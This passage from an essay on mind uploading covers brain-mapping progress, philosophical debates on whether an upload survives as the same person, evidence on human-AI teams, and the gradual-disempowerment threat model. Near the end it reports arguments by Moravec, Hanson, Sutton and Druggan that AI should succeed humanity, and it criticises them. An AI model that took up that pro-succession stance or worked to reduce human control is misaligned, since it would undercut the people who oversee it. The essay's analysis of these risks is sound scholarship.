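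In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex, a piece about the size of a grain of sand and about 1/500 of the whole brain. The map includes about 84,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the wiring with the activity.

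Running a large model is the easier part of copying a brain. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of simulated activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The researchers built the model from measurements averaged across many animals, so it is a model of a typical mouse cortex, not a copy of a particular one.

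### What a wiring map leaves out

A new map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to reproduce what the brain does. Biologists published the oldest wiring map, which shows the connections between neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody has a model that reproduces everything it does.

One reason is that neurons also communicate without direct connections. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the wiring map predicted many of the other neurons' responses poorly. Some neurons release chemicals that drift to distant cells, and a map of connections doesn't include those routes. It also shows the strength of each connection only roughly, by its size, and omits which channels a neuron has in its membrane and the rules by which connections change with experience.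 Without those rules, an upload might keep its old memories but be unable to form new ones.

Engineers may not have to measure all of this directly. They could record a living brain's activity and adjust the model until it behaves the same way, as the mouse researchers have begun to do for vision. They could also use molecular labels to mark different types of neuron before scanning them. No one yet knows how much detail a mind needs, but most neuroscientists think that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly. In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of 312 respondents agreed with that view, which is less agreement than someone would want before having their own brain copied.

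### How far off a human copy is

A team from Harvard and Google published images of a cubic millimeter of human cortex in 2024. The images filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times as large as that sample, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Max Schons, who helped write a 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, puts the recent cost of mapping a small animal's brain at about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for a worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

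Computers are closer to what is needed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simulating simple spiking neurons is enough, and about 10²² if the model must include the electrical behavior of each neuron's branches. The fastest conventional supercomputers passed the lower figure a few years ago. They would have to be about 5,500 times faster to reach the higher one. That is between 12 and 13 doublings, or about 17 years at Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months. The largest AI data centers are closer to the higher figure, though they calculate less precisely.

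Brain maps have improved much more slowly than computers. Scientists mapped 302 neurons in 1986 and 139,255 in 2024, which means the number doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away. At the old pace, the first human map would arrive around 2107. To meet Kurzweil's date of 2045, the number would have to double about every 13 months from 2024 on. Two maps make a very rough trend, and the old pace is probably too pessimistic because AI already does most of the tracing that people once did by hand. The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey were more pessimistic than the trend. Their median guesses for the first emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They answered before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics, and might give earlier dates now.

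AI can speed up the tracing and modeling, but it needs data from real brains, and the methods that produce these maps destroy the tissue. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, then cut it into slices less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick or wear it away layer by layer. Kurzweil's nanobots would scan a living brain from inside, but nobody has built one. Until someone does, a person would have to be dead already or die in the process of being uploaded. Apart from the question of whether a perfect copy would be the same person, this means nobody could go back to the original brain to measure what the scan missed.

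## Whether the person who merges would survive

An upload might behave exactly like the person whose brain was scanned even if that person did not survive. It might experience nothing, or it might be conscious but be someone else. Kurzweil's promise of very long lives depends on people surviving the change. If they do survive, Torres's claim that uploading amounts to extinction is much weaker.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who invented Otto and his notebook, described four options for humans in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He considered isolation, in which people and machines have little or no contact, a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Inferiority means sharing a world with superior machines. He doubted that this would work, because the machines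 would run so much faster than people, and he thought it might greatly diminish the significance of human lives. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves and live as the machines' peers.

Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match the machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely in the long run. Integration is therefore attractive only if people can survive uploading. He divided the question of survival into two: whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

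### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A being is conscious, in Chalmers's sense, if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to see red or feel thirsty. Nobody knows how a computer could have experiences, but he points out that nobody knows how neurons produce them either. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers, think that what matters is how the parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. His main argument for this is a thought experiment:

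1. A tiny machine attaches itself to one of a patient's neurons and learns how that neuron responds to every signal.
2. The machine takes over the neuron's work. The neighboring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient behaves as before.
3. More machines do the same to other neurons until none are left and a computer does all the work. The patient says throughout that nothing has changed.
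4. During the process, the patient's consciousness either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, turned a full mental life into nothing. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
6. If it faded, there was a stage at which the patient saw, say, only in black and white but sincerely described a red sunset. A person whose brain was working normally would have been badly wrong about their own experience.
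7. Consciousness therefore most probably stayed, and the fully digital patient is conscious.

Chalmers concludes that a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. A simulated computer really does compute, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. People can be mistaken about their own experience. For example, some people who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. But their brains are damaged, whereas every part of the patient's brain still functions. Fading would therefore be very strange but not impossible, and Chalmers himself allows that it is logically possible for the procedure to turn everyone into unconscious imitations.

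Step 2 is also open to doubt, because a machine has to duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does. A machine that copied a neuron's direct signals but not the chemicals it releases would be an imperfect replacement, and Chalmers's argument doesn't cover imperfect replacements.

Another objection is to the move from artificial neurons to software. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Some of its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer could not be conscious even if it ran human-level AI. They could accept that a brain of artificial neurons wired like the original was conscious, but deny that an upload in a data center was, because the processors there have a completely different physical structure. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on the replacement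 story to argue against this view, although he isn't trying to reject the theory outright.

Functionalists reply that critics should say exactly which structure a simulation lacks. If it matters to consciousness, engineers should include it in what they copy, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues. That is a fair demand, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks the missing ingredient is carbon. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes this objection, on which even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would feel nothing. (Such a duplicate might have other problems, since in air with plenty of oxygen it would breathe out sand.)

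### Schneider's two doubts

The philosopher Susan Schneider is much more worried than Chalmers about what merging would do to people. In *Artificial You* (2019), and in an extract from it, Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, she says nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, a person who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would become what philosophers call a zombie, which acts like a person but has no experiences. She also says that even if chips can support consciousness, a person who changes too much may no longer be the same person.

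Someone could be conscious after merging without being the same person, or be the same person without being conscious. An identical twin is conscious but is a different person from their sibling, and the same might be true of an upload and its original. Someone in a permanent coma has lost consciousness, but most relatives would say that the patient is still the person they know. A chip that destroyed consciousness might leave its owner in a similar state, though the body would keep talking.

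The two claims also apply to different procedures. The doubt about chips concerns replacing parts of the brain, so one chip could do great harm if it took over the wrong part. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* therefore recommends great care about adding even a single chip. This doubt does not apply to an implant like Neuralink's, which only records signals. The doubt about identity concerns how much a person changes, so it would apply equally to drugs or gene therapy. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then years later another that connects them to the internet, and then keeps adding enhancements. She asks at what point the result is no longer the same person.

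Schneider gives two reasons to doubt that silicon could support consciousness. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter to life, so they might also matter to consciousness. People also do complicated things without being aware of how, such as turning the light entering their eyes into a scene full of objects. The second reason is better because it shows that complex processing can happen without experience. But a functionalist can answer that the brain organizes its unconscious processing differently from its conscious processing, and that a faithful copy would preserve the difference.

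She also proposed the Chip Test to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace small parts of a patient's brain with chips, one at a time, while the patient was awake. If part of the patient's visual field disappeared, the patient would presumably notice, and the surgeons would stop. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but years of failure would give people reason to suspect that silicon can't support consciousness.

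David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that passing the test should not convince anyone who felt the need for it. Suppose a chip replaces the brain region that makes a patient feel thirsty. When the part of the brain that monitors the patient's feelings checks that region, a good chip returns the same signal the living tissue did. The patient then reports feeling thirsty, whether or not the patient feels anything. A skeptic who distrusts the reports of a patient whose brain has been fully replaced has little reason to trust those of a patient whose brain is half replaced, and someone who trusts both doesn't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could still show whether the chips preserved the brain's internal organization as well as its outward behavior.

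### What makes someone the same person

If chips can support consciousness, whether an upload would be the same person depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, people survive as long as their body, or at least their brain, stays alive. On a psychological view, they survive if their memories, intentions and character carry over in the right way. Other philosophers think survival depends on something further, such as a soul, that would not be included in a complete description of the body and mind.

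| Account | An added implant | Gradual replacement of the whole brain | A copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person survives, because the brain is still alive. | The person dies, though it is hard to say when. | The original is the person, and the copy is someone else. |
| Psychological | The person survives, unless memory and character change drastically. | The person survives if the mind carries over. | Both have an equal claim, so the account needs an extra rule. |
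| Soul or further fact | The person probably survives. | The answer is uncertain, though Chalmers thinks unbroken consciousness would be enough. | Nobody can tell from the facts about their bodies and minds. |

An implant is therefore the least controversial of the three cases. Even on the psychological account, whether the user survives depends on how much the implant changes them, not on the fact that it is a machine.

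Kurzweil holds a version of the psychological view. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists although the water is always new. He exaggerated when he wrote that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but people do survive the replacement of most of what they are made of. A biological theorist can agree, because a cell stays alive while it replaces its own molecules, whereas a chip replaces a cell that has died.

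Copying is harder for Kurzweil to explain. Schneider uses the example of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any time. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up in the new body. After the scan he is still lying in the scanner, as ill as before, and the android takes over his legal identity while he goes to live on the moon. Both have Sullivan's pattern, but Schneider argues that they can't both be Sullivan, any more than identical twins can be one person. If Kurzweil adds that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, only the man in the scanner is Sullivan, and people would not survive by uploading.

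Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy of it. A person could then exist in as many copies as a book can. This view fits Kurzweil's comparison of minds with computer files, but it conflicts with the leading theories of identity, and most people care about their own lives in a way that nobody cares about one copy of a novel.

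*Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) considers several possibilities for what an uploaded person would be, including the hardware. That view doesn't help show that people would survive Kurzweil's plan either, because the plan depends on moving the software to new computers. If an uploaded person were a particular computer, such a move would kill them.

### Two arguments that can't both be right

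Chalmers presents an argument on each side. In the pessimistic one, a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. This leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and his upload, DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with the better claim to Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. A scan that destroys the brain therefore seems to kill Dave and leave a copy.

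In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same work, and repeat this every month for 100 months. Losing 1% doesn't seem enough to end a person, so Dave survives each operation and must still exist after the last. The surgeons could instead do all this in a day, an hour or a second. Speed alone doesn't seem to determine whether Dave survives, so he should also survive if they replace everything at once.

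One of these arguments must be wrong, because they lead to opposite conclusions about the same procedure. The optimistic one resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. Dave might likewise die by degrees. Chalmers replies that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might be gradually killing them too. An optimist can also challenge the pessimistic argument by saying that Dave splits in two and survives as both.

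Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks over many years, but a ship built from scratch to the same plan is a new one. He is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual replacement of their brains, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to copy it. Judging by today's brain-mapping methods, copying a brain would probably destroy it.

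Most philosophers are more pessimistic than he is. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 27.5% of about 1,000 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive the replacement of their brain by a digital emulation. Another 54.2% favored the view that the person would die, and the rest gave other answers. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that makes a copy of a person out of new matter, and 35.2% favored survival and 40.1% death. Since that copy has a living brain, doubts about digital minds may explain much of the difference.

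### Parfit's view that survival is not what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people were asking the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. People have survived with only half a brain, so he would apparently survive if only one transplant worked. If both worked, there would be two people with his memories and character. He can't be both, because they are different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other, so it seems he no longer exists. But each transplant has gone as well as it would have alone, and Parfit asks how the success of the second could make the outcome a failure.

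Parfit concludes that people should care about psychological connection rather than identity. In his view, survival is worth having because someone tomorrow will remember what you did today and carry out your plans. Usually there is only one such person, so the distinction makes no practical difference, but it would if a machine made copies of you. Parfit considers a case much like Sullivan's, in which a man with a failing heart talks to his healthy copy on Mars, and thinks the man's situation is about as good as ordinary survival.

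*Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025), which summarizes Parfit's argument, suggests that people who accepted it might fear death less. Parfit did find it consoling. But the man with the failing heart will still feel his own chest pains and not his copy's, and many people will think this is what they care about. Parfit would say they are assuming a deeper self that doesn't exist. He may be right, but his examples do more to make this view attractive than to prove it.

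On Parfit's view, a person who merges gradually could approve of every upgrade and still become someone they had little special reason to care about before the first one. Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as a person normally keeps from one day to the next. Suppose each upgrade preserves 95% of the links. After 14 upgrades about 49% are left, because 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, so the final person isn't strongly connected to the first, although every neighboring pair is. Parfit called such a chain of overlapping strong connections continuity, and he thought connectedness mattered more.

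Ordinary life has the same effect over decades, and people don't usually regard growing up as a disaster. But merging would have a much larger effect. Kurzweil expects people to become a million times more intelligent within their lifetimes, and nobody knows how much of a person would remain important to such a mind.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, argues that radical enhancement, meaning improvement far beyond present human limits, can be irrational for the person who chooses it. *Humanity's End* (2010) presents an argument he calls Searle's Wager, after John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, people who upload themselves die. If Kurzweil is right, they gain a great deal, but people who refuse also do well, because medicine will have improved enormously by then. Agar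 thinks the extra gain isn't worth the risk of death.

This depends on the size of the gain as well as the risk. Count the life of someone who refuses as 1 and a successful uploaded life as U, and let p be the probability that uploading kills. Someone who wants the best average result should upload only if

(1 − p) × U > 1.

If an uploaded life is 10% better, uploading is worth the risk only when p, the probability that it kills the person, is below about 9%, but that limit rises to 90% if the uploaded life is ten times as good. Agar's wager against uploading is therefore strong for a healthy person who expects many more good years, and weak for someone who is about to die and has little to lose. It also has less force against gradual replacement if the surgeons can stop and reverse the first few steps.

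In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar also argues that even if uploading is perfectly safe, a change can be so large that it alters how people judge everything in their lives. He compares this to the story of the body snatchers, in which people are content after aliens take them over. Their contentment gives nobody else a reason to want to be taken over. He also fears that radically enhanced people would lose interest in their earlier experiences and stop recalling them, which would weaken the connection that Parfit cared about.

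One objection to Agar is that adults no longer want what they wanted at five, yet growing up was in their interest. His comparison is still partly persuasive, because a child has parents who have already grown up and can describe adulthood in terms the child partly understands. Nobody has yet become a million times more intelligent, and the first person to do so might not be able to explain it to anyone else. Agar is right that this person's approval afterward would be weak evidence that the change was good for them, but this doesn't show that it would be bad for them.

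### Vinge on selves that grow and join

In 1993, Vinge reached a similar difficulty by supposing that everything went well. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity can't really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape, so it has to grow to go on living. But once it had grown enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He thought the later being would be everything the original had been, and vastly more.

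Vinge suggests that people who want to live forever would have to choose between endless repetition and becoming so intelligent that they have little connection to who they were. But a person who steadily forgot old experiences might keep finding things new without becoming more intelligent, although this too would slowly weaken their links to the past.

Vinge found it strange that minds might be able to copy and combine parts of themselves. He expected superhuman beings to communicate far faster than people can speak or write, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. Suppose two people connect their brains for a year, share all their memories, and then separate. Each now remembers both childhoods. A biological theorist would count two people throughout, because there were always two living bodies. The psychological account implies that each person who emerges continues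 both of those who went in, so it is no longer clear which of them is bound by a marriage or debt from before the connection.

He suggested that future rules might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Surgery gives this some support. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, the two halves sometimes act as if each doesn't know what the other has seen. But bandwidth comes in degrees, so a court that used it to decide where one person ended would have to choose a threshold, and the connection between two minds could cross that threshold several times a day.

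Vinge thought this future was too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly. It may need new rules, but people deciding now whether to enter it still have separate minds and can reasonably ask what they would lose.

### What evidence could settle

The question of consciousness is at least partly scientific. Researchers can compare what happens in people's brains when they notice something with what happens when they miss it, and check whether rival theories predict the difference. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of this kind on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of two leading theories had agreed on in advance. The results challenged important parts of both theories, one of which was integrated information theory. Better experiments might eventually show that consciousness comes and goes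 with a particular pattern of organization, regardless of which drug or injury disrupts that pattern, or that it depends on some physical property of living cells that chips lack. Engineers could then check whether an upload had that pattern or property.

*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that scientific evidence can't show whether something nonbiological would be conscious, because everything scientists have studied so far is biological. They can use what they learn from healthy people to judge whether a patient in a vegetative state is conscious and, with more difficulty, whether an animal is. To judge a nonbiological system, they would need a deep explanation of why certain processes produce experience, and nobody has one.

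Researchers currently disagree widely about what consciousness requires. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each, from outward behavior and computation to physical causal structure, the living organism and its relation to its surroundings. They then calculate how likely an AI system is to be capable of consciousness, given someone's confidence in each level. For current language models, their estimates range from less than 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. An accurate upload would probably score higher than a language model on computation, because it would copy a brain known to be conscious. But it would lack a living body, so its overall score would also depend heavily on which theory someone preferred.

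A correct theory of consciousness would not settle whether Dave survived. Suppose scientists knew everything about his brain, the circuits of his upload, DigiDave, and the experiences of both. They would know that DigiDave was conscious, remembered Dave's childhood and believed he was Dave. Pessimists, who think Dave would not survive, would expect the same of any accurate copy.

Chalmers describes two views of whether Dave survived. On the first, there is a fact about his survival beyond how DigiDave's body and mind are related to Dave's, but no measurement would reveal it. On the second, once scientists have described those relations, there is nothing more to discover, and people can only decide how much the relations matter to them. Chalmers isn't sure which view is right.

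Asking uploads whether they survived wouldn't settle the question. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving brains, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Chalmers expects that once people see friends and relatives go through gradual uploading and behave normally, most will accept that the uploaded people survived. He is probably right about what people would believe, but a copy would behave the same way even if the original person had died in the process.

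## Whether humans would still count in a merged civilisation

People could survive a merger and still have little influence over what happened afterward. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a merged mind to do nearly all the thinking, and a merged society would probably leave most of its work to machines too. If the human part is slower and less able, competition might remove it, because anyone who waited for it would lose to faster rivals.

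### What a slow part costs

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the slow part of a job limits how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the remainder runs k times faster, the whole job runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Take a project that would need 1,000 hours of human work. Machines take over nine-tenths of it and work 1,000 times faster, so their 900 hours shrink to 54 minutes. People still need 100 hours for their tenth. The project now takes 100.9 hours, a gain of only about 9.9 times, and even infinitely fast machines couldn't raise that above 10. A rival that also gave the human tenth to machines would finish in one hour.

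Amdahl's law would apply to one person's thinking as well. If biological neurons had to do a tenth of the work in each thought, a cloud connection that did the rest 1,000 times faster would speed up the person's thinking less than tenfold. More bandwidth wouldn't help if the delay came from the neurons' work. Merged people who wanted to compete would therefore have a reason to bypass their biological neurons.

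But the calculation assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people usually give faster machines bigger jobs. Suppose people spend 100 hours setting goals and checking results, and machines spend another 100 hours doing work that would have taken people 100,000 hours. The whole project then runs about 500 times faster than it would with people alone. People can keep a role without slowing everything down, provided that each of their decisions covers an enormous amount of work. In this example, they do about a thousandth of the work and could hardly check the rest in detail.

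The pressure to remove people from decisions also depends on whether a rival can exploit the delay that human approval causes. A trading firm that waits ten seconds for approval may lose the trade, but a court can take months over a verdict without losing the case to another court.

### Mixed teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of what a person can add to a machine that keeps improving. In 1993 Vinge called for tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, tried something similar the next year, when he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer in a match that ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the machines had apparently offset much of his advantage in calculation.

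In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust.

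People could help the chess programs of 2005 because the programs calculated very well but sometimes misjudged long-term plans. As the programs improved, people had fewer mistakes to correct. Mixed teams were still winning freestyle events in 2014, but their advantage had largely gone by the end of the decade. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600, and the best humans about 2,850. If the two scales were comparable, a gap of 750 points would give the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(750/400)), or about 1.3 points in 100 games.

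Correspondence chess shows how little a human can add to a much stronger computer. Players have days to think about each move and may consult any program, yet nearly every game at the top level ends in a draw. Even a hard-working expert can rarely improve on the computer's moves by enough to win.

### Experiments with people and AI

A similar pattern appears outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74% of unaided people. But the teams did worse on average than the better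 of the two partners working alone, with a g of −0.23.

The result depended mostly on which partner was stronger. Teams outperformed either partner alone when the human was better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Teams also did worse than the stronger partner alone on tasks such as choosing among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on creative tasks, such as producing text or an image (0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

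Two tasks from one set of experiments suggest why the stronger partner matters so much. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the two partners' mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the bird task and 88% on the review task. Both teams could therefore have done better than either partner alone, but only if the person knew when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. People who score 55% at telling real reviews from fake ones do barely better than chance, so they have little basis for overruling the AI.

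Later experiments used more capable AI. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that, among 776 professionals developing product ideas at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. AI could apparently stand in for a colleague, but the researchers didn't test AI alone, so the result doesn't show how much the remaining person contributed.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their 2024 review in October with 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Teams of people and AI still did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The −0.35 comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It is somewhat worse than the 2024 figure, but the margins of error overlap, so teams haven't necessarily declined. Teams did better when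 people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers can't say whether this caused the improvement. AI agents did most of the review, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sensibly concludes from the earlier review that where AI already makes better decisions than people and the results can be checked, adding a person has repeatedly made the results worse, unless the collaboration was carefully designed. More decisions will meet these conditions as AI improves.

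However, nearly all these experiments used tasks with a right answer or an agreed measure of quality, such as identifying fake reviews. When a town decides whether to build a road through a forest, much of the disagreement is about what the residents want, and a machine could judge that more accurately than they do only if their wishes were already settled. People therefore have a better claim to choose goals than to choose methods, though somebody would still have to make the machines follow those goals.

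### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose influence even if no machine tried to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on. If AI could do most of this better and more cheaply, institutions that kept relying on people would lose to those that didn't, and ordinary people would have less and less to bargain with.

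Kulveit's team expects losses in one area to cause losses in others. A company that replaced its staff with AI could spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules. AI-produced media could make the change seem normal. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who objected.

There is some historical evidence that governments give rights to people they depend on. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had depended on millions of both. Several governments funded by oil instead of taxes allow little opposition. But Norway stayed democratic after companies found oil there in 1969, probably because its democracy was already well established. People may be able to keep their rights when a government no longer depends on them, if they secure those rights beforehand.

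Merging with machines would help people only if the human part still added something. If nearly all of a merged worker's value came from the machine part, an employer could rent the machine without the worker. Rainey warned that humans could become like mitochondria in a new kind of organism, but cells need their mitochondria, and the new organism might not need humans.

### Whether people would let it happen

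*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit's team, argues that people could lose their wages and still keep their economic power. If humans own the machines, they receive the income, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The result would be a dangerous concentration of wealth, but some humans would still be in charge. The reply's author guesses that a future in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

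Ownership is weaker protection than this suggests, because it depends on a government that enforces it. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects. English kings lost that power through open conflict, however. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. This counts against the idea that powerful people would become irrelevant without a struggle, but it is less reassuring for everyone else.

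Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual decline leave out resistance. They include many ways for one harm to worsen another but few ways for a society to notice and correct the harm. Jedlička also expects conflict to start before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of a technological Singularity could cause a sudden social break, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

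Some resistance has already begun. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) found that 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their community. But resistance works best early, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit's team expects people to lose this kind of leverage.

The reply also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might get them more of what they want than they could. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that a future outside human control could still be good for humans, but describes such an outcome as very hard to arrange, and especially unlikely if people lose control by accident.

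### The view that machines should succeed humans

Some thinkers would not regret losing control, because they regard intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The best-known version of this view is in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He expected the machines to work for humans at first and then, like grown children, to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away", but he thought very little need be lost in the process.

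Moravec also described how people might join the machines by uploading, but he didn't expect this to preserve them as they were. In a 1992 essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace", he argued that a human mind would be badly suited to life inside computers, and that uploaded people would have to replace one human trait after another with something more efficient, until they hardly differed from artificial minds that had never been human.

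Robin Hanson expects the era of uploaded minds to be short, perhaps only a year or two by ordinary clocks. In *The Age of Em*, a typical upload runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, while biological humans live in retirement on their investments. Two years would feel like 2,000 to the uploads, so the humans' property would have to survive as much political history as has passed since the Roman Empire. Hanson thinks later generations, whether or not they are machines, will have values that people today dislike, just as ancient people would probably have disliked many modern values. He sees no good reason to treat artificial descendants as enemies when people don't treat their biological descendants that way.

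Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argues that humans will inevitably be succeeded. His reasons are that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In a 2025 interview he acknowledged that the successors might be augmented humans as well as AI. He thinks people should prepare for succession and can take pride in it, as parents do in their children.

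Sutton's last step is doubtful, since the most intelligent people don't generally run countries or own the most land. An enormous gap in intelligence might matter more, as it does between humans and gorillas. But even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good. People try to put off death even though it is certain.

The comparison with children also obscures who would be harmed by succession. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* quotes an online exchange in which Michael Druggan spoke of passing the torch to a more intelligent species. Someone answered, "I would prefer my child to live," and Druggan called that selfish. He added that he hoped humans and superintelligence would coexist, but thought superintelligence valuable enough to justify the risk. Wanting a child to live isn't selfish in any ordinary sense. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, but they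 haven't agreed to let somebody else's invention replace those children.

A better reply accepts Druggan's concern for the long-term future. Intelligence may be worth little without conscious experience, and nobody yet knows whether machines have any. If they don't, humans could hand the future to successors who can't enjoy it. Waiting a century to find out would take only one ten-millionth of the time available to a civilization that might last a billion years. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated that cutting the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who cares about the total value of the future should therefore be in less of a hurry than most. Sutton could answer that nobody can organize the delay. He may be right, but that would be a reason to regret succession rather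 than welcome it.

### The dispute of November 2026

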